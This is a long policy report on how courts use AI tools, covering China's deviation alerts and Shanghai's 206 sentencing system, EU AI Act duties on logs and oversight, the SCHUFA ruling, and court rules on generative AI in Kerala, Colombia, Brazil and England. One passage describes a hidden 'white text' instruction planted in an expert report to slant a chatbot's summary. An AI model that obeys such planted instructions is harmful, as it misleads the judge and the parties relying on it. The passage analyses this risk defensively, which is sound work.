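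Luo also reports that judges start from the recommended outcome and then look for precedents to justify it, and that appeals mean less because the original decision already has the algorithm's apparent authority behind it. In one Jiangsu court, where software drafts whole judgments from templates, judges called the result "multiple-choice justice" and said they had little room to add their own views. These claims rest on interviews and documents. Luo doesn't give figures for how many judges changed a draft after a warning, or how often appeals succeeded before and after courts introduced the software.

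### How many courts use alerts?

Luo presents alerts as one of three main technologies behind China's court reforms but doesn't say how many courts have them or how often a warning leads to a conversation with the court's leaders. Nobody else seems to have published a count. The clearest named example is the platform of the high court in Jiangsu, a large province.

Some evidence suggests that practice varies widely. The Jamestown Foundation's *Automation and Digitalization of Justice in China's Smart Court Systems*, which analyzes a 2020 annual report on court technology, finds that there is no typical "smart court", although the general trend is towards more control and supervision. The University of Oxford also notes that some Chinese courts are better equipped than others. This fits the engineers' account that each court builds its own systems. However, the Supreme People's Court has encouraged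 courts to develop alerts since December 2022, so alerts are probably more common now than when the newspaper report appeared.

The newspaper may therefore have exaggerated a real practice in its claim about written explanations. Some judges have to justify departures to their superiors after receiving a warning, but it is not known how many courts require this.

### Shanghai's 206 system

The best numbers on how AI advice affects sentences come from Shanghai, where the high court and the technology company iFlytek developed a system for criminal cases known as "206". More than 400 officials from the courts, the police and the procuratorate (the prosecution service) advised about 300 iFlytek staff on the legal standards to build into it. The project first concentrated on consistency and evidence, and the system automatically checked that a case file contained every required item. The system,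 now in its fourth version, also learns from past cases to recommend sentences to prosecutors and judges. Courts and other judicial bodies in several provinces, including Anhui, Guizhou and Henan, have adopted similar iFlytek systems.

Wu and Lin's *Access to technology, access to justice* (2025) studies three uses of the 206 system in the judicial process. Their summary of that research, *When Algorithms Meet Justice*, reports data from Shanghai's procuratorate. The system uses more than 50 variables, such as the suspect's employment history and whether the victim has forgiven them. A prosecutor handling a theft can use it to find similar cases, help decide whether to detain the suspect, and predict the likely sentence.

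The prosecutor then recommends a sentence to the judge. Judges accepted 75.8% of the recommendations made with AI support and 65.6% of those made without it. Cases with AI assistance took 23% less time. Wu and Lin add that the system appears to reduce arbitrary detention and make sentences more consistent.

The gap of 10.2 percentage points is large. If using AI caused it, the system would have eliminated about 30% of the judges' rejections. But Wu and Lin don't say in their summary how cases came to be in each group, or whether the figures allow for differences between the groups. Prosecutors may have used the system mostly for simple cases, where judges tend to agree anyway.

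To see how much this could matter, suppose that judges accept 80% of recommendations in simple cases and 50% in difficult ones, and that AI changes neither rate.

| | Simple cases | Difficult cases | Overall acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| With AI | 86% of the group | 14% of the group | 75.8% |
| Without AI | 52% of the group | 48% of the group | 65.6% |

The difference in case mix alone reproduces the reported gap exactly. It could also explain the time saved, since simple cases take less time with or without software. A real mix this uneven may be unlikely, but a smaller imbalance could explain part of the difference. A fair test would compare cases with the same kinds of offense and similar evidence and pleas, or assign the system to prosecutors at random.

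The legal background also affects what an acceptance rate means. Wu and Lin report that 87% of Chinese criminal cases go through the plea leniency system, in which defendants admit guilt and accept punishment. Lin and Li explain in *Bindingness or Determinacy* that, under the 2018 Criminal Procedure Law, courts should "generally adopt" the prosecutor's recommendation in these cases. A judge who accepts a recommendation may therefore be following the law without knowing or caring whether the prosecutor used AI.

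Judges can also use the 206 system. If a prosecutor bases a recommendation on the same software that the judge consults, the recommendation will often match what the judge sees, and the judge may take the match as confirmation. That would count the same information twice, like counting Eric Loomis's arrests once in his record and again in his risk score. More such matches would make sentences more consistent without showing that they were better.

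### Anchoring, blame and defense lawyers

Wu and Lin raise three concerns from their fieldwork. The first is anchoring. Prosecutors who see the system's recommendation before forming their own view give it too much authority and find it very difficult to depart from, even when the facts might justify a different sentence.

In Wisconsin and Malaysia, the worry was that a score or recommendation might anchor the judge directly. In Shanghai, the influence can be indirect, because the software gives a number to the prosecutor, whose recommendation then becomes the judge's starting point. Lin and Li, who studied drunk-driving cases, suggest that prosecutors' recommendations of an exact sentence have this anchoring effect. As prosecutors made their recommendations more precise, they left judges less room to decide, which Lin and Li call "prosecutorial adjudication". A judge might therefore honestly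 report never having looked at the AI's output and still impose a sentence that began with it, so a rule that only requires judges to record their own use of AI would not reveal its influence.

The AI's prediction may also influence the defendant, because prosecutors can show it to them during plea negotiations. In Wu and Lin's example, the prosecutor says that the system predicts a sentence of three to five years and offers to recommend the lower end in return for a guilty plea. If the prediction is too high, the defendant may accept a bad deal that looks generous. The judge then receives a guilty plea and an agreed sentence, which seem to confirm the prediction.

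The second concern is that when a sentence turns out to be wrong, the prosecutor or judge can blame the algorithm, making it hard to tell whether they, the software or its developer were at fault. Albright's model of bail in Kentucky predicts a similar sharing of blame, but there it made judges more willing to release people, as the legislature intended. In Shanghai, sharing the blame makes it safer for prosecutors and judges to follow the system, whatever it recommends.

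The third concern, which Wu and Lin consider perhaps the most troubling, is the effect on the defense. Defense lawyers have no access to the system, can't challenge its algorithms and often don't know that the prosecutor has used it. Companies claim trade secrecy, which keeps outsiders from examining how it works. Loomis and Modili couldn't check the calculation either, but they knew the software's results and could object to them, which a lawyer in Shanghai can't do without hearing about the recommendation.

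Wu and Lin think that simple changes in procedure could deal with many of these risks. Judges could form an initial opinion before they consult the AI, and defense lawyers could have access to the same tools as prosecutors. But forming an opinion first would not help if the AI had already anchored the judge through the prosecutor's recommendation. To prevent that, prosecutors would also have to record their own view before consulting the AI, and disclose what it had recommended.

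### Statements and guidance in 2026

On March 9, 2026, Zhang Jun, president of the Supreme People's Court, told the national legislature that courts must develop AI trial systems steadily and prudently. He said the technology must remain "assistive" and only judges can bear judicial responsibility, according to Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026). He was repeating the principle in the 2022 opinions, with more emphasis on caution.

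Judges' workload may make it hard to keep AI in an assistive role. The Supreme People's Court reports in the draft text of the speech (最高人民法院, 2026) that about 37.5 million cases were before Chinese courts in 2025, up 10.8% on the year before. Courts completed 36.2 million, up 8.9%, so cases arrived faster than judges could finish them. A judge under that pressure has less time to check a recommendation, and even less to argue with a superior about a deviation alert. Making the judge solely responsible for mistakes could then backfire, because the judge's safest course may be to choose a sentence that sets off no alert.

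In May 2026, a group from Shenzhen's intermediate court, a data institute and two universities raised a related worry in *司法领域智能体技术应用指南* (孟 and 刘, 2026), a guide to AI agents in courts. It warns that core judicial powers could become "hollowed out" if they pass improperly to software. Agents are programs that plan and carry out tasks with some independence, so they can shape a case well before they recommend anything, for example by deciding which documents to look up. The guide offers general principles to judges, court staff and developers, and stresses that AI should assist and that power and responsibility should stay together.

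The Supreme People's Court issued further national guidance on AI in September 2026. Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that it covers how courts should assess liability when AI causes harm, such as when a chatbot generates a false, defamatory statement. The 2022 opinions appear to remain the main national text on judges' own use of AI, and they don't require a judge to tell the defendant what the software recommended.

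## The European Union: logs and human oversight for AI used in courts

China's Supreme People's Court said in a policy opinion that judges may decline AI assistance. The European Union's AI Act requires providers (the companies or agencies that develop and supply AI tools) to build a similar freedom into high-risk court tools, so that the person overseeing a tool can ignore its output. The tools must also log their operation automatically. But the Act doesn't require judges to consult a tool or to record why they followed its output. The main duties start in December 2027, so nobody yet knows how courts will carry them out.

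### Which court tools count as high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses. Point 8(a) covers tools meant to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and the law, or apply the law to a specific case. According to the examples in the European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, a tool meant for either kind of help is covered.

A tool's classification depends on the purpose its provider gives it. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that a provider can't take a tool off the high-risk list just by having a judge review its output, because the review doesn't change the tool's purpose. The guidelines and the examples are both drafts, and the Commission opened a five-week consultation on them on May 19, 2026, according to a law firm's summary, William Fry's *EU Publishes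 Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026).

Under the European Commission's text of *Article 6*, a listed tool is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it doesn't materially influence the decision. To qualify, it must do one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already finished, detect patterns in past decisions or deviations from them, or do preparatory work for someone else's assessment. A tool that profiles people never qualifies. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as future behavior.

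The draft examples show where the Commission would draw the line:

| Tool | Draft classification |
|---|---|
| Drafts a judgment or its reasoning | High-risk |
| Selects precedents by analyzing the facts of the case | High-risk |
| Searches a database by keyword or area of law | Outside point 8(a) |
| Sorts new claims by type, such as contract or inheritance | Exempt |
| Sorts claims and also recommends whether to admit them | High-risk |
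| Proofreads a judgment without changing its content | Exempt |
| Points out facts that a finished draft fails to address | Exempt |
| Transcribes hearings | Outside point 8(a) |

A provider can't avoid the rules by splitting a tool into harmless parts. For example, a system for repetitive cases might extract facts from the claim, find similar decisions and suggest text for the new decision. Extracting facts would be exempt by itself, but the Commission would classify the whole system as high-risk because the combined output may influence the decision.

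The exemption for detecting deviations would matter if a European court wanted alerts like Jiangsu's. It covers tools that are not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. A program that compares last year's sentences across judges would probably qualify, but an alert that predicts a sentence and pushes the judge to change an unfinished draft probably wouldn't.

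The rules focus on a system's intended purpose, so a general chatbot whose provider never meant it for judicial work doesn't become high-risk just because a judge pastes a case file into it. Courts have to deal with that use mainly through their own policies.

### Two headings for sentencing tools

The European Commission's draft guidance appears to put sentencing tools under two headings. It places tools that estimate the risk of reoffending for criminal courts, as COMPAS does, under point 6, which covers law enforcement. These tools profile people, so they are always high-risk. A tool that recommends a sentence based on past cases, like Malaysia's, fits point 8(a) better because it helps apply the law to the facts.

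The heading a tool falls under affects what the defendant learns. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 26*, a court that uses a high-risk tool to help decide someone's case must tell that person so. For tools used for law enforcement purposes, Article 26 refers instead to a 2016 directive on personal data in criminal justice. The directive's list of what authorities must disclose doesn't mention AI or profiling. A defendant given a risk score may therefore have a weaker right to be told about the software than one given a recommended sentence, although the score could do just as much harm.

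### When the duties start

These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. An amending regulation of July 8, 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III. The regulation cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national enforcement as reasons. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published only one standard for high-risk AI, on quality management. Developers therefore have no finished European standard for what a court tool's log should contain.

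If a court's tool was in service before December 2, 2027, the Act applies to it only once someone significantly changes its design. But providers and users of tools intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if the design hasn't changed. A court that installed a sentencing tool in November 2027 could therefore use it for more than two and a half years without the new safeguards.

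Courts that use AI must already take measures to help their staff understand it, though the amended text doesn't require them to guarantee any particular level of understanding. The right to an explanation formally applies from August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's text of *Article 86*. But the rules that make a tool high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so a defendant who invoked the right today would probably fail.

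### Logs that last at least six months

The provider must build the tool so that it can record events automatically throughout its life. Under *Article 12*, as published by the Future of Life Institute, the log must cover events relevant to three purposes, all of which concern the software: identifying risks or substantial modifications, monitoring the tool after its release, and monitoring its operation in use.

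Article 12 sets minimum contents for logs only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match and who verified the result. The article has no such list for court tools, so a log could meet the three purposes without naming the judge who read a recommendation.

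The court must keep the logs it controls for a period suited to the tool's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Six months is short for a criminal case, because the court could delete the log before an appeal court hears the case. A court could reasonably conclude that a sentencing tool's purpose requires longer storage, but the Act doesn't tie the period to the end of appeals.

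A 2026 paper, *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, argues that logs of inputs, outputs and errors are not enough for compliance when people and AI work together. It proposes also recording when authority passes between person and machine, when someone checks the output, and who is responsible for the final decision. Such a log would be much closer to a reliance record, but the proposal goes well beyond the wording of Article 12. The paper illustrates it with an invented hiring process and a dispute over an airline's chatbot, not with a court's use of AI.

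### Oversight by someone who can refuse

The European Commission's text of Article 14 requires the tool to be provided to the court in a form that lets the people overseeing it understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, stop it, and decide "in any particular situation" not to use it.

Most of this duty falls on the provider, which must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. An on-screen warning and a page in the manual might meet that requirement, but Loomis's case gives reason to doubt that warnings have much effect. Article 14 doesn't require a judge to check a recommendation before adopting it, though for most biometric identification, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

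The court has its own obligations as the "deployer", the Act's word for an organization that uses a system under its authority. Under Article 26, it must:

- follow the provider's instructions for use;
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative;
- monitor the tool, and suspend it and notify the provider and the authorities if it may present a risk;
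- comply with the registration rules for public authorities, and not use a tool missing from the EU database.

Judges already have the authority to reject a recommendation, but training and support are harder to provide. A judge with ten minutes for each file has little time to find out whether the tool is wrong. The Act leaves it to the court to organize the resources for oversight.

### The right to an explanation

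*Article 86*, in the European Commission's text, gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer makes a decision about them "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk tool. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. A prison sentence easily meets those conditions. The court must then clearly and meaningfully explain the tool's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

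This is the closest the Act comes to making a judge explain reliance on a tool, and it applies whether the judge follows the tool or departs from it. But the judge has to explain only afterwards, and only on request. Since nobody has to record the tool's role at the time, the judge may have to reconstruct it from memory, as Loomis's judge did. A judge who says the recommendation made no difference could also argue that the decision was not "on the basis of" the output, so no explanation is due.

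EU or national law can also restrict the right, and it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. An opinion piece published by AlgoSoc argues that the right may have limited practical impact because it overlaps with a similar one in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

### Who can read the logs and enforce the rules

The court can read the logs it holds, and the provider can read those under its control. The Act gives the defendant a right to an explanation but not to the log, so the defendant's access to the log would depend on national rules about evidence and disclosure.

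A national market surveillance authority enforces the rules. For court tools, the European Commission's text of *Article 74* requires this to be the data protection authority or a body that meets the same conditions. The authority can obtain the provider's documentation and training data, and it can see the source code if it needs the code to assess compliance and other checks have proved insufficient. That is more than Loomis or Modili could get, although the authority must keep the information confidential. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can request documents through this authority when their work requires it. The Commission's AI Office supervises many tools whose maker also built the underlying model, but the 2026 amendments exclude tools for the administration of justice from its supervision.

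The same article bars the authority from affecting judges' independence or interfering with their judicial work. The authority can presumably ask a court administrator whether the logs exist and whether the judges had training. It can't tell a judge to give a recommendation less weight, and asking why the judge followed one would probably also count as interference. That question is for an appeal court, which may never see the log. Member States also decide how far fines apply to public bodies, so a court that breaks the rules may not be fined.

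### How this differs from a duty to consider

The EU's AI Act does not require judges to consult an AI sentencing tool or weigh its output, whereas Kentucky law requires judges to hear a defendant's risk level before setting bail. Kentucky wanted judges to use a tool they might otherwise neglect, while the EU is more concerned that judges will trust such tools too much.

Recital 61 of the Act fits this reading. As reproduced by DATUREX, a German data protection firm, it states that AI may support judges' decision-making power but should not replace it. A Member State could still try to pass its own law requiring judges to consider AI recommendations. Judges who could read a recommendation and then reject it would remain free to decide, but requiring them to open the tool in every case would conflict with at least the spirit of Article 14, which protects the choice not to use it at all.

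The Act doesn't create a record of only the cases where judges depart from an AI recommendation, but courts could still end up with one. The law firm DLA Piper advises organizations to record and analyze overrides, and a court might do that without also recording when judges agree with the AI.

### What a sentencing tool's log would show

Suppose a court uses a tool that recommends sentences for fraud. The defendant took €40,000 and has two earlier convictions. The judge opens the case in the tool at 10:02, sees a recommendation of 18 months with ten similar cases, and closes it at 10:03. That afternoon the judge imposes 18 months. The log in this invented example is more detailed than Article 12 clearly requires:

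| Log entry | What it reveals | What it does not reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Opened at 10:02 | The judge's account was in use before sentencing | Whether the judge had already chosen a sentence |
| €40,000, two convictions | Which facts the tool used, so someone can find an error | Whether the judge checked them |
| 18 months, ten similar cases | What the tool recommended | How much weight the judge gave it |
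| Closed at 10:03 | The screen was open for about a minute | Whether the judge read the cases elsewhere |
| Software version | Which model produced the result | Whether the judge understood its limits |

Three judges could have produced identical entries in this log after using the tool in different ways. The first had settled on 18 months the night before and used the tool as a check. The second had planned to impose 14 months and moved up to 18 after seeing the recommendation, which may have been anchoring. The third copied the figure without reading the file, which is automation bias.

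The log would still help people find faults in the software. New Jersey's tool, for example, wrongly counted a charge against Mercedes as pending. If the tool had made a similar mistake, such as counting a dismissed charge as a conviction, the log entry would show it. The defense could then ask for a new sentence if it learned of the entry in time.

### SCHUFA: when a score is itself the decision

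The EU's Court of Justice has instead considered how much a score influenced the person who made the final decision. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. When she asked how SCHUFA had scored her, it gave her the score and a general outline of its method but withheld the weights as a trade secret.

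Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and laws that contain safeguards. SCHUFA argued that it had made no decision, because it only supplied a number and the lender decided.

The Court of Justice rejected that argument on December 7, 2023, in case C-634/21. It reasoned that "decision" is broad enough to include the calculation of a score, and that SCHUFA produced the score automatically. The score also had a significant effect, because the German court that referred the case had found that banks refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was low. A credit score is therefore an automated decision in its own right when the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the Court of Justice pointed out, there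 would be a gap in protection, because SCHUFA could refuse to explain its method on the grounds that it hadn't made the decision, and the lender couldn't explain a method it didn't know.

Loomis was in a similar position because his judge could not explain how COMPAS weighed his answers. Under SCHUFA's reasoning, a judge's signature doesn't prove that a person made the decision. If a civil court's software drafted payment orders and the judge signed nearly all of them unchanged, a debtor could argue that each draft was an automated decision. The GDPR applies to civil courts, but it lets Member States restrict these rights to protect judicial proceedings. Data protection authorities can't supervise courts acting in their judicial capacity, so the debtor would probably have to raise the argument on appeal.

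The ruling applies to criminal courts only by analogy. When authorities process personal data to prosecute crimes or carry out sentences, the 2016 directive applies instead of the GDPR. Article 11 of the directive uses nearly the same words as the GDPR about decisions based solely on automated processing, which is the best argument for reading the two alike. But Article 11 allows such decisions if national law authorizes them with safeguards, including at least a right to human intervention, and a government could argue that a hearing before a judge satisfies that right. The directive's right of access also doesn't include the GDPR's right to information about the logic behind an automated decision, so a defendant who persuaded a court to extend the ruling might still not learn how the score worked.

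The defendant would also have to show that the judge drew strongly on the score. Judges in Virginia and Malaysia often departed from their tools' recommendations, unlike the banks in SCHUFA. A high rate of agreement wouldn't prove reliance, as Virginia's sentencing guidelines show. The defendant needs evidence of how the judge used the score in this case, but the AI Act doesn't require anyone to record that when the decision is made.

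## Court rules on generative AI: who must record its use

Courts have written their own rules for judges who use ordinary chatbots, which the AI Act's logging duties barely cover. These rules differ widely. In the Indian state of Kerala, district courts must record every use of AI. Colombia's Constitutional Court expects judges to disclose it to the parties. In Brazil, the court's computer system must log it, but the judge chooses whether to mention it in the decision. Judges in England and Wales generally don't have to describe their use of AI.

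### No single recommendation to accept or refuse

Suppose a homeowner sues a builder over a leaking roof, and the judge uses a chatbot to condense 300 pages of expert reports into two, answer a question about the deadline for suing, draft the factual background from the judge's notes, and rewrite a clumsy passage of the judge's reasoning. The chatbot never recommends which side should win, but if its summary leaves out one expert's doubt about when the leak began, the judge may get the deadline wrong.

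Without a recommendation to compare with the decision, a rule requiring judges to explain why they departed from one would never apply, and a court couldn't calculate how often its judges agree with the chatbot.

A judge who asks an AI "Why was the builder negligent?" will probably get a more one-sided answer than one who asks "Was the builder negligent?", so a record of the answer without the question can mislead.

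The process is also harder to repeat than the sums on a Virginia worksheet, because a chatbot may answer the same question differently the next day. The documents may contain text that the judge never saw. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), for judges in England and Wales, warns about "white text", hidden wording that software can read but people can't see. If a party hid an instruction in an expert report telling the chatbot to play down the leak, the judge's question would still look neutral in the record, and someone would need the original file to find out why the summary was slanted.

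Records of AI use can therefore differ in detail. A basic record shows that someone used AI in the case. A fuller one adds the tool, the task and how a person checked the result. The most complete record contains the questions put to the tool, the documents it was given and its answers. Only this record would let an outsider trace how the expert's doubt went missing, but it also reveals the most about how the judge worked.

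### Kerala: an entry for every use

The Kerala High Court issued its policy in July 2025 for the state's district judges and their staff, including interns. Bar and Bench's *In a first, Kerala High Court issues policy for use of AI* reports that courts must keep "a detailed audit of all instances" in which they use AI tools, including the tool used and how a human verified the result. This audit is a record that courts keep of their own use, rather than an outside review. The guidelines the article lists don't require courts to record what the AI produced or how it affected the decision, so the audit is only a partial record of reliance.

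The policy bans judges from using AI to reach any finding, order or judgment. They may use only tools that the High Court or India's Supreme Court has approved, which rules out ChatGPT and DeepSeek. *Policy Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in District Judiciary*, a summary in the database of Colombia's Universidad de los Andes, describes the policy as mandatory and says violations can lead to disciplinary action.

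The threat of discipline probably makes the record least reliable for the most serious uses of AI. A judge who has an approved tool translate a witness statement has no reason to hide it, but one who asks ChatGPT whether the witness is credible has broken two rules, and recording it would amount to a confession.

The record could also fill up quickly. The policy's warnings about accuracy extend to legal databases that use AI to summarize search results. If every search in such a database counts as a use, a judge who runs 20 searches a day would have to make about 400 entries a month, and most would soon consist of the same few words.

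None of the ten guidelines specifies who must read the record or lets the parties see it. Judges and staff must report errors in an approved tool's output to the Principal District Court, whose judge forwards them to the High Court's IT department for a safety review. This could reveal that a translation tool keeps making the same mistake, but the guidelines don't require anyone to tell the litigant whose evidence it mistranslated.

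Another gap is that the policy applies to district courts but not appellate courts, as Jhalnia (2025) notes in *Bench and Bot*. The policy does not require an appellate judge who uses AI to summarize the trial to record that use, even though a mistake at that stage is harder to correct.

### Colombia: disclosure to the parties

Colombia's rule grew out of a case in which a judge voluntarily disclosed using AI. A mother had brought a claim against a health insurer over charges and services for her autistic son, including transport to his therapy. The appeal judge asked ChatGPT legal questions about autistic children's right to health and included the questions and answers in the judgment's reasoning, according to a Constitutional Court press release (Corte Constitucional (2024)).

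In *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024), the Constitutional Court examined whether a judge's use of ChatGPT had violated due process. It found no violation, because the judge had reached and justified the decision before consulting ChatGPT. For future cases, it set out duties of transparency and responsibility. Judges must make clear how they used AI and where its results appear, so that the parties can contest them. They must also be able to justify using it and explain how they verified the information.

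Of the four sets of rules, only Colombia's is designed to inform the parties. A party who reads the chatbot's answer in the judgment can point out if it misstates the law, which isn't possible when the only record is on the court's server.

The finding that the judge formed a view before using ChatGPT is less secure, because the order of paragraphs in a judgment doesn't prove the order of events. A time-stamped copy of the conversation and a dated draft of the judgment would have been better evidence.

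The case may also have taught judges that it is safer not to disclose their use of AI. The Constitutional Court could examine the use of ChatGPT because the judge had been open about it. If the judge had paraphrased the answers without naming their source, the court would probably have had no AI question to review. The duty to disclose depends on judges reporting themselves, and judges who have misused AI have the least reason to do so.

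A party who discovers an undisclosed use of generative AI can argue that it violated due process. The argument may well fail if the judgment contains enough independent reasoning, since such reasoning is largely why the judgment in this case survived.

The Constitutional Court ordered the national judiciary council to send the ruling to every court, so the council wrote a plain-language explainer (Consejo Superior de la Judicatura, 2024). In December 2024 the council adopted *Acuerdo PCSJA24-12243* (Consejo Superior de la Judicatura, 2024), which sets guidelines for the whole judicial branch. In a survey of more than 3,000 court employees reported by the Consejo Superior de la Judicatura (2024), 30% said they used AI at work and 91% wanted internal guidelines. The figures cover court personnel in general, so they don't show how many judges used AI in their decisions.

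### Brazil: the computer logs it, the judge may mention it

Brazil's National Council of Justice (CNJ) regulates all the country's courts except the Supreme Federal Court. Under the CNJ's *Resolução nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025*, judges who use generative AI to help write a decision may choose whether to mention it there, but the court's internal system must automatically record the use for statistics, monitoring and possible audits.

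An automatic log doesn't depend on the judge's honesty, which is a clear advantage over the rules in Kerala and Colombia. But it records only the AI use that goes through the court's system. If the court has no AI tool of its own designed for judicial work, judges may subscribe to a commercial one. They must then give the court information about their use, which the court passes on to a national committee on AI. For these tools, the CNJ also relies on judges to report their own use.

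The resolution also sorts tools by risk:

| Use | Classification in Brazil |
|---|---|
| Predicting reoffending from someone's traits or behavior, to justify a decision | Banned |
| Reaching conclusions about how the law applies to specific facts | High risk |
| Evaluating evidence in a contested case | High risk |
| Writing supporting text on the judge's instructions, for the judge to finalize | Low risk |
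| Detecting patterns in decisions, or deviations from them | Low risk |

The ban would probably cover Kentucky's checklist, Virginia's risk tool and COMPAS. But drafting is treated more leniently than in the European Commission's draft guidelines, which class a tool that drafts judgments as high-risk.

Whether a judge is using AI to draft or to decide can depend on the wording of a single prompt. In the roof case, "Draft a paragraph rejecting the claim because the deadline has passed" is a low-risk use because the judge has already decided. With "Has the deadline passed?", the tool would apply the law to the facts. That use is high-risk, and judges may not use private tools for it. An auditor needs to read the prompt to tell these uses apart, but the resolution doesn't require the log to contain it. Commercial tools that courts buy must also protect privacy by design, including by offering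 the option not to store prompts or to delete them. An auditor could then learn from the log that AI helped with a decision, but not whether the judge used it lawfully.

People outside the courts can learn more about which AI tools the courts use than about how AI was used in a particular case. The CNJ must publish a list of AI applications in the courts with their risk levels, and each electronic case system must display the models it uses and their versions. The bar association, prosecutors and public defenders have access to audit and monitoring reports. Courts must also give the public general notice that they use AI. However, the resolution doesn't expressly entitle parties to see the log for their own case, so they may never learn that the judge used AI if the judge didn't mention it.

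The resolution makes judges fully responsible for their decisions and the information in them, but its enforcement is gentler than Kerala's. The national committee monitors compliance "without disciplinary character", though it can report violations to the body with power to act. Judges who don't expect automatic punishment may be more willing to admit mistakes. Courts must tell the committee about any incident that harms a system's operation, data security or services within 72 hours of identifying it.

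The resolution took effect in July 2025, and courts had a year from its publication to adapt existing projects. CNJ's *Resolução nº 674, de 25 de março de 2026* (2026) changed the committee's membership but not the rules on logging and disclosure.

### England and Wales: responsibility without a usage record

Under the English guidance, last updated in October 2025, judges are "not generally obliged to describe the research or preparatory work" behind a judgment, and generative AI may be a "secondary tool" for that work. They are still "personally responsible for material which is produced in their name", and must always read the underlying documents and check AI output before relying on it.

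The duty to read the documents goes further than a warning about bias, because a judge who reads the 300 pages of expert reports may notice that the summary left something out. But nothing records whether the judge did the reading, and a judge who read only the summary could sign the same judgment as one who read everything. Reading everything also takes up most of the time that the summary was supposed to save.

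The guidance does not recommend AI for legal research that the judge can't verify. It also does not recommend AI for legal analysis, on the grounds that public chatbots' reasoning is unconvincing. This reason will matter less as chatbots improve, but a convincing draft is harder to check because it gives the judge less cause for suspicion.

In October 2026, Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI, issued the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (Rose, 2026) reports that the responsible judge must now review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work, and "remains fully accountable". Judges may use only approved tools, which must keep data in the UK and have web access disabled. Scottish Legal News' *England* adds that AI may not determine outcomes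 or displace judicial reasoning, and that a steering group will assess new tools before courts use them.

Neither account mentions a duty to tell the parties or to record each use. The statement is meant to complement the 2025 guidance, so judges apparently still don't generally have to describe their preparatory work. "Approve" could come to mean clicking a button in an approved tool, which logs the click, but it could also just mean signing the judgment.

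As in Brazil, measures that protect privacy can also destroy evidence. The 2025 guidance advises judges to turn off chat history in public chatbots where possible, so that the company permanently deletes conversations after 30 days. This makes sense for confidentiality, but if a party appeals two months later, the judge may no longer be able to consult the conversation.

Courts may soon ask for more disclosure of AI use from witnesses than from judges. Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026) reports that the Civil Justice Council, an advisory body, has recommended that people declare any AI use in preparing witness statements and expert reports. One reason for the difference is that a witness statement is evidence, and its value depends on whether the account is the witness's own. A judgment has to stand on its stated reasons, which an appeal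 court can examine regardless of their source. This argument is weaker for findings of fact, because if the judge relied on an AI summary of the testimony, the source of the words matters in a judgment too.

The four sets of rules compare as follows:

| | What judges or courts must do | Who can see the record | Consequence of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kerala | Record each use, the tool and the human check | No reader specified | Possible disciplinary action |
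| Colombia | Disclose and justify the use | The parties | Possible due process challenge |
| Brazil | Log AI help with drafting automatically; mentioning it is optional | The court and its auditors | Monitoring, possible referral |
| England and Wales | Review, verify and approve the output | No usage record required | The judge answers for the judgment |

### Two faulty orders in the United States

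In 2025, two US federal judges had to withdraw decisions that contained errors from generative AI. MeriTalk reports that an order by Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi named plaintiffs and defendants who weren't parties to the case, misquoted a statute and cited declarations by four people unconnected to the case. The other decision, by Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey, attributed invented quotations to the defendants.

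Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked both judges whether AI was involved. Wingate (2025) replied on October 21, in a letter about a temporary restraining order in a case brought by a teachers' union. Both judges acknowledged that their staff had used generative AI, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. Reuters' *Two federal judges say use of AI led to errors* (2025) reports that they also said the decisions had not gone through their chambers' usual review. Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) reports that Neals blamed a law student intern, whose school, he said, strictly prohibited AI in internships.

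A usage record might not have prevented this. Kerala's rule would have required the intern to record the tool and the check, but someone already breaking a ban might not have complied. Colombia's rule could have worked only if the judge had known that AI was used. Brazil's log would have recorded the use automatically if the intern had worked in the court's own system, but not if the intern had used a public chatbot without telling anyone. The English rule would have made both judges responsible without alerting either to the problem.

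Even when the record is complete, someone has to compare a quotation with its source to find out whether it is false. A record would have helped most if the court's filing system had refused any order without an entry for the human check, because both decisions were filed without review. The clerk or intern could still have entered a false answer, but could not have filed an unchecked order by oversight.

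A record would have been more useful after the mistakes were discovered. The judges issued the decisions in the summer, but their explanations became public only in late October, after a senator had written to them. With a record, each court could have found the cause within a day and looked for other decisions that the same person had drafted with AI.

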